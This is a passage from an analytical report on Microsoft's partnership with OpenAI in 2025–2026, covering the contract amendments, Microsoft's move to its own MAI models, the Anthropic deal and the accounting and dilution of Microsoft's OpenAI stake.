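Microsoft and OpenAI issued a joint statement the same day to reassure customers and investors that the October terms still applied (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft kept its exclusive licence, and the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged. The revenue share had always covered money from OpenAI's partnerships with other cloud companies, so Microsoft would receive part of what OpenAI earned through Amazon.

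The companies did make one term more precise. In October they had written of "API products", but they now described Azure as the exclusive cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no record of earlier requests. Any stateless requests that came from OpenAI's work with Amazon would still run on Azure, as would OpenAI's own products, including Frontier, its platform for business agents. But agents often need to remember what they have already done, so the new wording seemed to leave room for Amazon to host services that kept such a memory. Those services could become a large part of the market.

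According to Directions on Microsoft, Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action. The reassurance lasted two months.

### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement in almost identical posts, saying it would "simplify" their partnership. Altman and Nadella had reportedly negotiated it personally over the previous few weeks.

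The amendment ended Azure's exclusivity, so OpenAI can now sell all its products through any cloud provider. Microsoft remains its "primary cloud partner", and new products will launch on Azure first unless Microsoft cannot, and chooses not to, support the capabilities they need. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

In exchange, Microsoft stopped sharing revenue with OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). It had been paying OpenAI 20% of its revenue from selling OpenAI's models on Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 at the same percentage, but their total is now capped. The companies did not publish the cap, but it is reportedly $38 billion, according to Outlook Business'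 *OpenAI and Microsoft have capped total revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*.

These payments are now "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". In October the companies had agreed that the payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. Willison concluded from the new wording that the AGI clause was dead, and Directions on Microsoft read it the same way. They are right about the most valuable terms, because an AGI declaration can no longer stop the payments, and Microsoft no longer has exclusive rights that one could end.

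It is less clear what happened to the smaller terms. In their April posts, the companies discussed IP only "for models and products", so the October rule on research methods may still apply. If it does, the panel could still end Microsoft's access to those methods before 2030. The posts also don't mention the compute thresholds, which apply until OpenAI declares AGI, or Microsoft's freedom to build its own models. In June, however, Suleyman was still describing that freedom as a benefit of the October contract.

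For Microsoft AI, the loss of exclusivity makes little practical difference. Microsoft can still adapt OpenAI's models and use them in its products. On its earnings call that month, Microsoft said it was "innovating on OpenAI IP" to improve its products and lower their running costs. One example was Researcher, a Copilot tool that now varies how much it reasons with the complexity of the request. The licence lasts five years beyond the 2027 deadline, so Microsoft would still have OpenAI's models if its own fell short.

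The $250 billion Azure commitment also stayed in place. The companies left it out of the April posts, but Microsoft included it in its annual report for the year to June 2026, according to the Polish technology site CentrumXP's *Microsoft po raz pierwszy wyjawił, ile zarobił na współpracy z OpenAI*. Microsoft received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI that year, including both Azure services and the revenue share. The revenue then came in faster, reaching $10 billion in the quarter to 30 September, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). Even if all of that were Azure spending, OpenAI would need more than six years at the same rate to buy $250 billion of services.

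The table combines the April amendment with the October terms that the companies have not publicly replaced.

| Subject | Current term | Agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Free to pursue it alone or with others | October 2025 |
| AGI work that uses OpenAI's IP | Unpublished compute thresholds until OpenAI declares AGI | October 2025; not mentioned in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's models and products | Non-exclusive licence through 2032 | April 2026 |
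| OpenAI's research methods | Access through 2030, or until the panel verifies AGI if sooner | October 2025; not mentioned in April 2026 |
| Sales of OpenAI's products | Any cloud, normally on Azure first | April 2026 |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Reportedly 20% of revenue through 2030, up to a reported $38 billion | April 2026 |
| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | No revenue share | April 2026 |
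| OpenAI's Azure purchases | An additional $250 billion | October 2025 |

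## Why does Microsoft want its own models when it can use OpenAI's?

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models runs through 2032, so it could keep selling Copilot for another six years without training a model of its own. The best-supported reason for training its own anyway is that it wants to pay its partners less. It also needs something to use when the licence ends. OpenAI and Anthropic sell to the same businesses as Microsoft, which would like more control over its customers' data and the design of its products. Suleyman also thinks AI is too valuable to leave to other companies.

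### The cost of other companies' models

Each time someone uses Copilot, Microsoft has to run a model, and the cost depends partly on who made it. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Will Use Anthropic Models in Office 365 Copilot* cited a September 2025 report from The Information that Microsoft could use OpenAI's models at no extra cost under their long-term agreement. To use Claude, it would have to pay Amazon, whose cloud hosted Anthropic's models. Microsoft still needs chips and electricity to run OpenAI's models. The Star's *Microsoft replaces OpenAI, Anthropic with own AI in some apps* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes the arrangement with OpenAI only as a discount.

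At Microsoft's Build conference in June 2026, Suleyman said that Microsoft pays Anthropic a lot of money for Claude and that the goal was to "reduce and ultimately eliminate that cost". He did not say how much Microsoft pays.

Microsoft also expects its own models to need less computing power. On its April 2026 earnings call, it reported early signs of a 67% gain in GPU efficiency from its transcription model and up to 260% from its image model. If those gains mean more work per chip, the same transcription job would need about 40% less GPU time, and the same image up to 72% less. But both models are specialised, and neither could do the work that Microsoft pays Anthropic for.

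### What Microsoft moved in July 2026

On 7 July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Microsoft had started using MAI models for some work in Excel and Outlook that had previously relied more on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Its source, a person familiar with the work, said the MAI models were handling tens of thousands of prompts a week. Microsoft declined to comment.

Fifty thousand prompts is a tiny amount for Microsoft. *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) noted that Copilot processes many millions of prompts each week. If the total were 10 million, 50,000 would be 0.5%. *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft was choosing tasks where its own models had an advantage in cost or data residency (the country where a customer's data stays). OpenAI and Anthropic still handled most of Copilot's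 traffic.

Two weeks later, Microsoft described part of the change in *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026). It said its engineers had taken MAI-Code-1-Flash, a small coding model already available in GitHub Copilot, and trained it further with reinforcement learning in a practice version of Excel. Microsoft claimed that the new model was as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 at the most common Excel tasks and cheaper to run. Microsoft was working on similar models for Outlook, PowerPoint and Copilot Chat.

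Neither Bloomberg nor Microsoft put a figure on the savings. The most specific claim was that Microsoft can run the Excel model on Nvidia's older H100 and A100 chips. This may matter more than the direct saving, because Microsoft is short of capacity and running spreadsheet requests on older chips frees newer ones for paying customers or training. Amy Hood said on the July earnings call that demand still far exceeded supply, according to StatementDog's Chinese-language summary, *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*.

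### Suppliers that are also competitors

For three years Microsoft was the only cloud company that could sell OpenAI's models to other businesses. Even so, those businesses bought more access from OpenAI directly than from Microsoft, according to Muppidi and Holmes in *Microsoft Has Generated More Than $30 Billion in Revenue From OpenAI’s Technology*. Microsoft has since given up that exclusive right, so it will probably find these customers even harder to win.

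OpenAI and Anthropic have also been building workplace applications that compete with Word, Excel and Microsoft's other office software, according to PYMNTS. An AI company with its own office product has little reason to help Microsoft make a better one. It could charge Microsoft more, or add a new ability to its own product first. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to American regulators, says that many of the partners on which its AI strategy depends also compete with it, and that changes in Microsoft's access to their technology could make its products less competitive.

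Nadella has raised the same worry on behalf of other industries. The Decoder's *Microsoft's AI revenue reportedly depends on OpenAI for 70 percent* reports that he has been promoting open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and warning that a few proprietary models could capture the value of entire industries. Microsoft made its own fortune from proprietary software, which makes the warning somewhat hypocritical but may also be why Nadella takes the danger seriously.

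Microsoft's licence with OpenAI protects it from the worst of this until the end of 2032, but Suleyman expects self-sufficiency to take years. If Microsoft waited until 2031 to start, it would have to negotiate a new licence while its own models were still unproven, and OpenAI could then ask for almost any price.

### The arrangement with Anthropic

Microsoft also reduced its dependence on OpenAI by turning to a rival, Anthropic, which makes Claude. In September 2025 The Information reported that Microsoft would add Claude to Copilot in its office applications. The American Bazaar, summarising that report, wrote that Microsoft executives thought Claude Sonnet 4, then Anthropic's latest model, was better than OpenAI's technology at some functions. OpenAI's models remained the default.

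Two months later, on 18 November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a much larger deal with Microsoft, under which it would buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Azure and contract for up to a gigawatt more. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion, according to CRN Asia's *Amazon-Backed Anthropic inks Microsoft, Nvidia deals*. Many reports leave out the "up to" before Microsoft's $5 billion. If Anthropic and Microsoft spend the full amounts, Microsoft will receive six times as much in Azure sales as it invests, although it must pay for the data centres and chips that Anthropic uses.

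Microsoft also agreed to offer Claude across its Copilot products and to customers of Foundry, its service for building software on AI models. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted that this made Claude the only frontier model on all three of the biggest clouds, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's. Nadella sought to reassure OpenAI, saying it "remains a critical partnership for Microsoft", according to Technology Record's *Microsoft, NVIDIA and Anthropic reveal major AI partnerships*.

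The deal gave Microsoft a second supplier of frontier models, which is useful if OpenAI falls behind or becomes difficult to work with. But it didn't make Microsoft self-sufficient, and it added to the costs that Suleyman now wants to eliminate.

### Control over data and design

A business that uses Copilot may send it contracts, medical records or unpublished accounts, and will want to know which companies handle them. Copilot customers could already use OpenAI models that Microsoft ran on Azure. In July 2026, Microsoft told administrators about a new option in a notice titled *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor*, meaning an outside company that handles customers' data on Microsoft's behalf. The option sent requests to OpenAI's own infrastructure, which gave customers the latest models sooner.

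The setting was off at first, but Microsoft planned to turn it on for eligible customers who did nothing by 24 July. Those who refused could keep using the Azure versions but might lose some Copilot features. So customers that wanted OpenAI's newest models as soon as possible had to let OpenAI process their data. Microsoft could spare customers that choice with its own model, because it could release and run the newest version itself.

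Still, data control is a weaker reason than it first appears, because Microsoft already runs many OpenAI models on its own servers and could do the same with open-weight models. It needs its own frontier model for data control only if customers insist on the latest abilities without involving an outside company.

Control over design is a better reason. Microsoft knows how people use Excel and can train a model on Excel's own tools. Farhadi wants to offer customers something similar through "frontier tuning", in which Microsoft adapts a model to one organisation and keeps that organisation's data and working methods out of shared models. "We all thought that IP is your data," he told GeekWire. "But we learned that IP is also how you work." For example, a hospital's way of deciding which patients to see first may be worth as much to it as its records.

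Microsoft can post-train OpenAI's models, as Suleyman's team did before the 2025 contract. But with its own model it can also change the architecture and pre-training data, and it doesn't have to wait for OpenAI to decide what comes next.

### Self-sufficiency or cost-cutting?

Suleyman presents self-sufficiency as much more than a way to save money. The Executive Brief's summary of one of his interviews, *Microsoft’s Mustafa Suleyman says superintelligence is near, but Microsoft must stand alone*, includes the phrase "most valuable technology of all time". On that view, a company of Microsoft's size cannot depend indefinitely on someone else's intellectual property. At Build, he described the seven models Microsoft released there as building blocks for superintelligence, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*.

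Farhadi's account is much more practical. When GeekWire asked him about AGI, he replied, "I don't understand what that means." He thinks the industry is moving from a "Frontier Lab" era, in which companies competed to train the best model, to a "Frontier Ecosystem" era, in which they compete to fit models into customers' data and software. He prefers cheaper, specialised models, so for him self-sufficiency seems to mean that Microsoft and its customers can choose how their models work and what they cost.

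Others think Microsoft mainly wants to save money. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Moving to Internally Developed AI Models in Office Apps* (2026) treated the Excel and Outlook changes as evidence that Microsoft was moving beyond developing models to cutting costs on a large scale.

Microsoft's instructions to its engineers support that reading. In August 2026 Jay Parikh, who runs its CoreAI engineering group, told staff to use OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most of their work in GitHub Copilot. The Next Web's *Microsoft’s AI business is booming*, citing CNBC, quotes him as saying this would bring "greater value from our token investment". The instruction makes financial sense if Microsoft pays extra for Claude and already has rights to OpenAI's models, and an executive whose main concern was independence from OpenAI would be unlikely to give it.

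Cost-cutting does not explain the 2027 goal very well. The savings so far have come from small models that do common tasks cheaply, and Microsoft could build plenty of those without trying to match the best models in the world. A frontier model is expensive to train and will probably be expensive to run. Microsoft most likely has one team working toward two aims. It builds small models to save money now, and it wants a frontier model so that it will not have to depend on another company later.

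### How much of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI?

Microsoft disclosed $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026. Bloomberg then estimated that OpenAI accounted for about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, which seems to contradict any claim that Microsoft is independent of OpenAI.

Microsoft did not publish the 70% figure or its total AI revenue for the year, so Bloomberg estimated the total. In the spring, Microsoft had said its AI business had an annual run rate of $37 billion, up 123% from a year earlier. A run rate scales revenue from a short period up to a full year, so for a fast-growing business it is higher than the revenue of the year just ending. According to Zitron, in *Microsoft Disclosures Suggest OpenAI Sales Account For Around 70% Of FY26 AI*, Bloomberg assumed that growth continued at 123% and estimated revenue of about $34 billion for the year. Dividing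 $24.1 billion by $34 billion gives 71%.

OpenAI's share of Microsoft's AI revenue depends somewhat on which period the run rate reflects. If $37 billion was the average pace for January to March, steady growth of 123% a year does put the year's total at about $34 billion. If it was the pace at the end of March, the total would be closer to $31 billion, and OpenAI's share would be more than three-quarters. Zitron also used the full $37 billion as the total, which gives about 65%. These calculations assume that Microsoft counts everything it receives from OpenAI as AI revenue. If it does, OpenAI's share was almost certainly well over half.

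Microsoft depends on OpenAI as both a customer and a supplier. OpenAI pays Microsoft for computing and for the cost of developing models, and gives it a share of revenue. If OpenAI stopped paying, Microsoft would lose income and might have expensive data centres standing empty, but Copilot would still work. If Microsoft lost access to OpenAI's models and had no good replacement, Copilot would get worse or stop working, even if OpenAI kept renting as many servers as before.

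Training MAI models reduces Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI as a supplier but not as a customer. Microsoft could replace every OpenAI model in Copilot, and OpenAI's share of its AI revenue might not change. The Next Web confuses the two kinds of dependence when it treats OpenAI's 70% share as a sign that Microsoft's own models and its investment in Anthropic have failed to spread the risk. To reduce that share, Microsoft would have to sell more AI to other customers. Anthropic's $30 billion of Azure purchases should help, and so would better Copilot sales.

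The $24.1 billion was only 7.3% of Microsoft's total revenue of $331.8 billion for the year, so the 70% doesn't mean that the company as a whole depends on OpenAI. Microsoft also reported that Azure's revenue for the year passed $100 billion, so OpenAI accounted for less than a quarter of it even if all its payments were for Azure. Zitron therefore goes too far when he argues that Microsoft has spent more than $260 billion on capital projects since 2022 largely to prop up one client.

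Being a big customer gives OpenAI some power as a supplier, though. Microsoft would be reluctant to fight over access to technology with a company that has promised to buy $250 billion of Azure services. OpenAI also owed Microsoft $6 billion at the end of June, about three months' worth of revenue at the year's average rate. If OpenAI ran short of money, Microsoft could lose a large customer and some of the money it is owed while its main supplier of models was in trouble. Good models of its own would at least let Microsoft keep Copilot running, and it could train better ones on some of the chips OpenAI no longer used.

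### Why not keep buying the best model?

Microsoft could leave the expense of training models to others and buy whichever model is best at the time. That approach has already worked. When its executives decided that Claude was better at some office tasks, they added it to Copilot within months. Microsoft offers its cloud customers more than 11,000 models, according to The Next Web, and GitHub Copilot includes models from Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company Moonshot as well as OpenAI. As long as several companies compete for the lead, none can easily charge Microsoft whatever it likes, and cheap open-weight models hold prices down further.

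Building in-house has drawbacks compared with using OpenAI's models. Microsoft has to pay for training whether or not the model turns out well, and even a leading model may be overtaken within months. Training also takes up chips that Microsoft could rent to customers. Microsoft tells investors in its reports that developing its own AI models could raise its costs, reduce its margins and expose it to operational risks. These risks are real, though companies also list remote ones in such reports.

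Nadella says Microsoft needs variety. "You can’t depend on any one model," he said on the July earnings call, adding that companies may need several models to fix problems that one of them causes (Fortune, 2026). He also said Microsoft designs its platform so that customers can switch models at any time, including to ones they have trained themselves. But this argument supports buying models from several suppliers just as well as it supports Microsoft building its own.

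Microsoft's size is a better reason to train its own models. When it buys a model by the token, its bill rises with every request, but much of the cost of training a model is the same whether a thousand people use it or 50 million, roughly the number of GitHub Copilot users. A small company should nearly always buy, but Microsoft has enough users to make the training cost per user very small, at least for models that handle common tasks.

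Bargaining power may be a stronger reason for Microsoft to build a frontier model than the saving on each request. The market is competitive today, but two or three companies could pull so far ahead that open-weight models no longer hold their prices down, and Microsoft competes with all the likely winners. Even if Microsoft rarely used its own frontier model, having one would let it refuse a bad price from Anthropic, or from OpenAI after 2032. This works only if the model is good enough that Microsoft could switch to it without customers complaining.

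## What happened to Microsoft's OpenAI stake after the $122 billion funding round?

Microsoft says its share of OpenAI fell from about 27% at the end of March 2026 to about 25% at the end of June, as OpenAI took in money from a $122 billion funding round. Unless Microsoft buys more, its share will drop to about 23% once OpenAI has issued all the shares it sold. At the price the new investors paid, though, Microsoft's stake is worth about $197 billion, up from $135 billion in October 2025.

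### The stake before the round

Microsoft's percentage had already fallen once before this round. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganised its for-profit business as a public benefit corporation, which is supposed to weigh a public purpose alongside profits, and the two companies revised their contract. According to the announcement, reproduced by invest24, Microsoft held roughly 27% of the new company, worth about $135 billion. Without OpenAI's then-recent funding rounds, it would have held 32.5%.

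Microsoft's 27% stake is "as-converted diluted", which means it counts all convertible securities as ordinary shares and includes the shares OpenAI has promised to employees. The announcement described the 32.5% only as "as-converted", so part of the drop may come from counting promised shares. If the two figures are comparable, the newer investors had taken about 17% of the company.

The day after the announcement, Microsoft told investors, "we have roughly 10Xed our investment". Its stake was valued at $135 billion, a little over ten times the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI since 2019.

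### Who put in the $122 billion

OpenAI announced the round at $110 billion on 27 February 2026, the same day it announced its partnership with Amazon. Amazon promised $50 billion, and Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank promised $30 billion each. More investors joined over the following month, and OpenAI closed the round at $122 billion. The round valued the company at $852 billion including the new money, or $730 billion without it.

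OpenAI named Microsoft among the participants but gave no amount. Microsoft's accounts suggest that it put in very little. Its total funding commitment to OpenAI stayed at $13 billion throughout. It had paid $11.7 billion of that by the end of December 2025, according to Game Industry Library's *Microsoft 10-Q Q3 FY2026* (2026). Microsoft reported $11.8 billion at the end of March and $11.9 billion at the end of June. Even if both increases were purchases in the new round, they would come to less than 0.2% of it. They could just as well be late instalments of earlier commitments.

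A large purchase would also show up elsewhere in the accounts. To stay at 27%, Microsoft would have had to buy 27% of the new shares for about $33 billion. On 31 March, Microsoft's stakes in OpenAI and the other companies it accounts for in the same way had a combined book value of only $11.1 billion. That was $5.1 billion more than nine months earlier, and Microsoft's recorded gains on OpenAI were enough to explain the whole increase. At the end of June, all its shareholdings without a market price came to $24.6 billion, still less than the purchase would have cost.

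### How dilution works

When a company sells new shares, its existing owners keep the ones they have, but each share becomes a smaller fraction of the total. OpenAI was worth $730 billion before the new money and $852 billion after it. An owner that bought nothing would therefore keep 730/852, or about 86%, of its old percentage. For Microsoft:

27% × 730 ÷ 852 ≈ 23.1%

The round diluted Microsoft's share of OpenAI from 27% to 23.1%, but at the price investors paid, the stake kept its value because OpenAI received cash for the shares it issued. The stake was worth about $197 billion both before the new money, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion, and after it, at $852 billion. It had risen from $135 billion because investors were willing to pay more for OpenAI, whose implied value was $500 billion in October and which new investors valued at $730 billion by February.

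### Why Microsoft still reported 27% in March

In its report for the quarter to 31 March, Microsoft put its stake at approximately 27%, which did not appear to reflect the round. In its annual report three months later, it put the stake at approximately 25%. In the quarterly report, Microsoft attributed the year's decline only to OpenAI's reorganisation, but in the annual report it also cited "other funding activity".

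The most likely explanation is that OpenAI issues shares as investors pay for them, and that much of the money came in after March. Amazon, for example, agreed to pay $15 billion at first and the other $35 billion only when certain conditions were met. The table shows what Microsoft's share would be at different stages if it bought no new shares.

| New money counted | Microsoft's share |
|---|---|
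| None | 27.0% |
| $58 billion | 25.0% |
| $87 billion (all except Amazon's last $35 billion) | 24.1% |
| $122 billion | 23.1% |

By this estimate, OpenAI had issued a little under half of the new shares by the June count. Because Microsoft rounds its percentages, the shares issued by then could have raised anywhere from about $29 billion to $89 billion, but not the full $122 billion. The full round would have reduced a stake that rounded to 27% to between 22.7% and 23.6%. The estimate ignores new shares for employees. If OpenAI issued many of those, it had sold fewer to investors than estimated.

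The date of the count may have contributed. Microsoft's accounting rules let it record investments of this kind up to three months late when it cannot get the information in time, so the March figure might be based on OpenAI's position in December. But Microsoft must still account for important events in between, and a $122 billion funding round would surely be one. A delay also cannot explain the June figure by itself, because even a count three months old would date from when the round closed. If OpenAI had issued all the shares by then, Microsoft's stake would have been about 23%.

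A change in how Microsoft counts shares is a less likely explanation. The October announcement used a diluted count, while Microsoft's later reports describe the stake only as "as-converted". They may therefore leave out some shares promised to employees, which would make the percentage look higher. But Microsoft reported a stake of about 27% in October, December and March, so the wording made no visible difference before the new money arrived.

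Microsoft's earnings release for the quarter ending in September gives OpenAI's effect on profit but not the size of its OpenAI stake, so it doesn't show how many more shares OpenAI had issued by then.

### Is the stake worth $197 billion or $228 billion?

Microsoft holds 26.79% of OpenAI, according to a reported capitalisation table, which lists a company's owners and their shares. At a valuation of $852 billion, that stake would be worth about $228 billion.

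Valuing Microsoft's stake at 26.79% of $852 billion, or about $228 billion, is probably about $30 billion too high. The 26.79% seems to be a more precise version of the old "roughly 27%", which would mean it leaves out the new shares, while the $852 billion includes the money investors are paying for them. Without that money, the valuation is $730 billion, and 26.79% of that is $196 billion, almost the same as the estimate from 27%.

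The $197 billion estimate has the advantage of not depending on how quickly the investors pay. The round set a price for Microsoft's shares, and OpenAI can issue more shares at that price without changing what Microsoft's are worth.

However, Microsoft might not get that price if it tried to sell. Investors in a private company often negotiate protections, such as the right to get their money back first if the company fails, and pay more for shares that have them. Valuing every share at the newest investors' price can therefore overstate what the older ones are worth. A sale this large would also need one very large buyer or several buyers.

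### How the stake affects Microsoft's profits

Most of that $197 billion does not appear in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft uses the equity method, which accountants apply when an investor can influence a company but does not control it. The investor records what it paid for its shares, then each quarter adds its part of the company's profits or subtracts its part of the losses. The current value of the shares does not affect the recorded amount unless that value falls so far that the investor has to write them down.

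OpenAI loses a lot of money, so for years the stake reduced Microsoft's profits. Microsoft recorded losses on it of $1.5 billion before tax in the year to June 2024 and $4.8 billion in the year to June 2025, then a gain of $6.5 billion in the year to June 2026. Its net gain over the three years was only $0.2 billion, although the stake's market value had risen enormously.

Microsoft accounts for its OpenAI stake using a method called hypothetical liquidation at book value. Its accountants take OpenAI's assets minus its debts, at the values in OpenAI's books, and work out how much Microsoft would receive if OpenAI paid out that amount to its investors. The change over the quarter in what Microsoft would receive is its profit or loss from the stake. Microsoft uses this method instead of multiplying OpenAI's losses by its ownership percentage because its rights in a liquidation differ from its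 share of ownership.

Outsiders therefore cannot easily calculate OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts. In the quarter to September 2025, OpenAI's losses reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion. Windows Central's *Microsoft obscures OpenAI's $11.5 billion loss last quarter* puts OpenAI's loss at $11.5 billion, the result of dividing $3.1 billion by 27%. But the $3.1 billion is an after-tax figure, and the 27% dates from a reorganisation that OpenAI completed after the quarter ended. Microsoft's accounting method also does not necessarily assign it 27% of OpenAI's loss. OpenAI clearly lost billions of dollars that quarter, but $11.5 billion is only a rough estimate.

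### How owning less can produce a profit

An investor can record a gain even when its percentage stake shrinks. Suppose a company's assets minus its debts come to $10 billion, and an investor owns 30% of it. The investor's part is $3 billion. The company then sells new shares to other people for $20 billion, and those shares make up 10% of the enlarged company. The investor now owns 27%, but the company's assets minus its debts come to $30 billion, so the investor's part is $8.1 billion. The investor records a gain of $5.1 billion, although it sold no shares and received no cash.

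The gain arises because the new investors paid much more per share than the value on the company's books. Microsoft says most of its gain came from OpenAI's October 2025 reorganisation. It recorded $5.9 billion of net gains before tax in the nine months to March 2026, even after the September quarter's heavy loss. Although the profit was only on paper, Microsoft reported a higher tax rate for the nine months, partly because it had to allow for future tax on the gain.

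om.co's *What Microsoft's 10-Q Says About OpenAI* incorrectly describes this gain as Microsoft marking up its stake to match OpenAI's latest valuation. That would have put the stake on Microsoft's books at nearly $200 billion in March, but it was carried at no more than $11.1 billion, the total for all of Microsoft's equity-method holdings.

Microsoft could still record a gain if OpenAI's next share sale is at a flat or lower price, although the same article warns that such a sale would reverse its gains. In the simple version of the method, an existing owner gains whenever new investors pay more than the book value per share, even if they pay less than the previous investors did. Microsoft's book value for the stake is less than 6% of its value at the latest price, so OpenAI's valuation could fall very far before a share sale caused Microsoft a loss. OpenAI's ordinary operating losses are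 the more immediate threat to Microsoft's reported profit.

Microsoft's gain on its OpenAI stake in the June 2026 quarter was surprisingly small. If OpenAI received about $58 billion from new investors, a 25% share of that cash would be more than $14 billion, but Microsoft gained only about $0.6 billion before tax. Its share of OpenAI's losses would explain some of the difference, and the liquidation method probably explains much of the rest. If the new investors have first claim on the money they put in, their cash adds little to what Microsoft would receive in a liquidation, and so little to its profit.

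### A gain in June, not a loss

Microsoft recorded a gain of about $600 million on its OpenAI investment in the June quarter. *Microsoft logs $3.2B from Anthropic investment, but OpenAI was a mixed bag* (Bort, 2026) mistakenly reported a $600 million markdown.

Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $35.8 billion for the quarter, or $35.3 billion without OpenAI, so OpenAI added about $0.5 billion after tax. Before tax, Microsoft's gains from OpenAI rose by a similar amount, about $0.6 billion, from $5.9 billion for the first nine months of its financial year to $6.5 billion for the full year.

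The other quarters provide one more check. For the quarter to December 2025, Microsoft (2026) reported net income of $38.5 billion, or $30.9 billion excluding OpenAI. In the March 2026 quarter, OpenAI cost the company only $14 million (Microsoft, 2026). The table also includes the September 2026 quarter, from Microsoft's *FY27 Q1* earnings release.

| Quarter to | OpenAI's effect on Microsoft's net income |
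|---|---|
| September 2025 | −$3.1 billion |
| December 2025 | +$7.6 billion |
| March 2026 | −$0.01 billion |
| June 2026 | +$0.5 billion |
| September 2026 | +$0.2 billion |

The first four quarters add up to a gain of about $5 billion, which matches Bort's own full-year figure. With a $600 million loss in June, the total would have been less than $4 billion.

The layout of Microsoft's tables may have caused the mistake. To show its results without OpenAI, Microsoft subtracts any gain from OpenAI and lists the subtraction in brackets, which accountants normally use for losses. The September 2026 gain of $207 million therefore appears in brackets.

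These swings can make Microsoft's results misleading, so the figures that exclude OpenAI are a better guide to how its own business is doing. Net income grew by 60% in the December 2025 quarter, but by only 23% without OpenAI. In the September 2026 quarter it grew by 32%, against 18% without OpenAI, mainly because the loss had lowered net income a year earlier.

### OpenAI's plans to list its shares

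Microsoft could sell its stake much more easily if OpenAI listed its shares on a stock exchange. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that OpenAI was preparing to list in the last quarter of the year. By the spring, analysts at the data company PitchBook thought mid-to-late 2027 was more realistic, according to om.co.

Their two main reasons were that OpenAI had reportedly missed several monthly revenue targets and that it had promised to spend more than $1.15 trillion on infrastructure from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon. Those contracts last for years, but with revenue running at roughly $25 billion a year, OpenAI would still have to grow very quickly to pay for them. The Wall Street Journal also reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, had told colleagues she was worried about affording future computing contracts. Altman and Friar called the report "ridiculous".

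A listing document would probably answer the remaining questions about Microsoft's percentage stake, because companies that sell shares to the public in the United States normally have to name their largest owners. It would also show which shares have special rights.

If OpenAI listed its shares, Microsoft would not automatically record its stake at market price. Accountants usually presume that an investor with at least 20% of a company has enough influence to use the equity method, whether or not the shares are listed. At 23%, Microsoft would be only slightly above that threshold. Its stake would fall to 20% if OpenAI sold about $134 billion of additional shares at the $852 billion valuation, or if Microsoft sold roughly an eighth of its holding. Below 20%, Microsoft might have to start recording the shares at market price. It could then report a very large one-off gain, and its profits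 would rise and fall with OpenAI's share price.

### Owning part of a competitor

The stake is worth $197 billion, which is about one and a half times Microsoft's net income for the year to June 2026 and more than five times its research and development spending that year. It is also about five times the reported $38 billion cap on OpenAI's revenue-share payments. Microsoft therefore has a strong interest in OpenAI's success while it tries to build models that are just as good.

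These aims conflict less than they seem to. If Microsoft's models took so much business from OpenAI that its value fell by $100 billion, Microsoft's stake would lose about $23 billion to $25 billion, and the other owners would bear the rest. Microsoft would gain overall if the business it won was worth more than a quarter of the value OpenAI lost. Using MAI models in Copilot should hurt OpenAI less than selling them to OpenAI's own customers, since Microsoft no longer pays OpenAI a share of revenue.

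The stake also gives Microsoft some protection if it misses its 2027 goal. If OpenAI stays well ahead, its shares will probably become more valuable, and Microsoft would benefit from progress its own researchers could not match. That protection is only financial, because owning the shares does not entitle Microsoft to OpenAI's models after the licence ends in 2032.

The stake also does not let Microsoft run OpenAI. In 2023, when Microsoft held a larger percentage, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman without consulting it. This suggests that Microsoft lacked control even then, although om.co now calls it "no longer the controlling investor". Microsoft's accountants have concluded that it does not control any company of this kind in which it invests.

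om.co also compares the arrangement to the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when the equipment maker Lucent lent its customers the money to buy its products. Lucent's sales looked excellent until the customers went bankrupt, and its shares fell from $84 to less than $1. In om.co's view, Microsoft's investment similarly comes back to it as cloud revenue. That was a fair description of the early years, but it does not fit 2026. Microsoft paid OpenAI only about $0.2 billion between December 2025 and June 2026, while it received $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI over the full financial year. Most of that money must have come from OpenAI's customers and its other investors.

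The comparison with Lucent is more useful as a warning about what would happen if OpenAI ran out of money. OpenAI's shares would probably lose value just as it cut its spending on Azure, so Microsoft could not count on selling the stake to replace the lost income.

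## What computing capacity is Microsoft assembling to train these models?

Microsoft's main sites for training AI are its Fairwater data centres in Wisconsin and Georgia. The research group Epoch AI expects the Wisconsin site to become the largest AI data centre it tracks, but only in 2028, after Microsoft's 2027 deadline. For now, several rival sites are much bigger. Suleyman's team also has to share Microsoft's machines with OpenAI, Anthropic, Azure's other customers and Copilot, and Microsoft has not disclosed how much capacity the team gets.

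### What a large training run needs

A single chip would take too long to train a frontier model, so developers divide the work among tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips specialised for the arithmetic AI uses. Most of Microsoft's accelerators are Nvidia GPUs. Its Fairwater sites use Nvidia's GB200 system, which puts 72 GPUs in one rack, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe.

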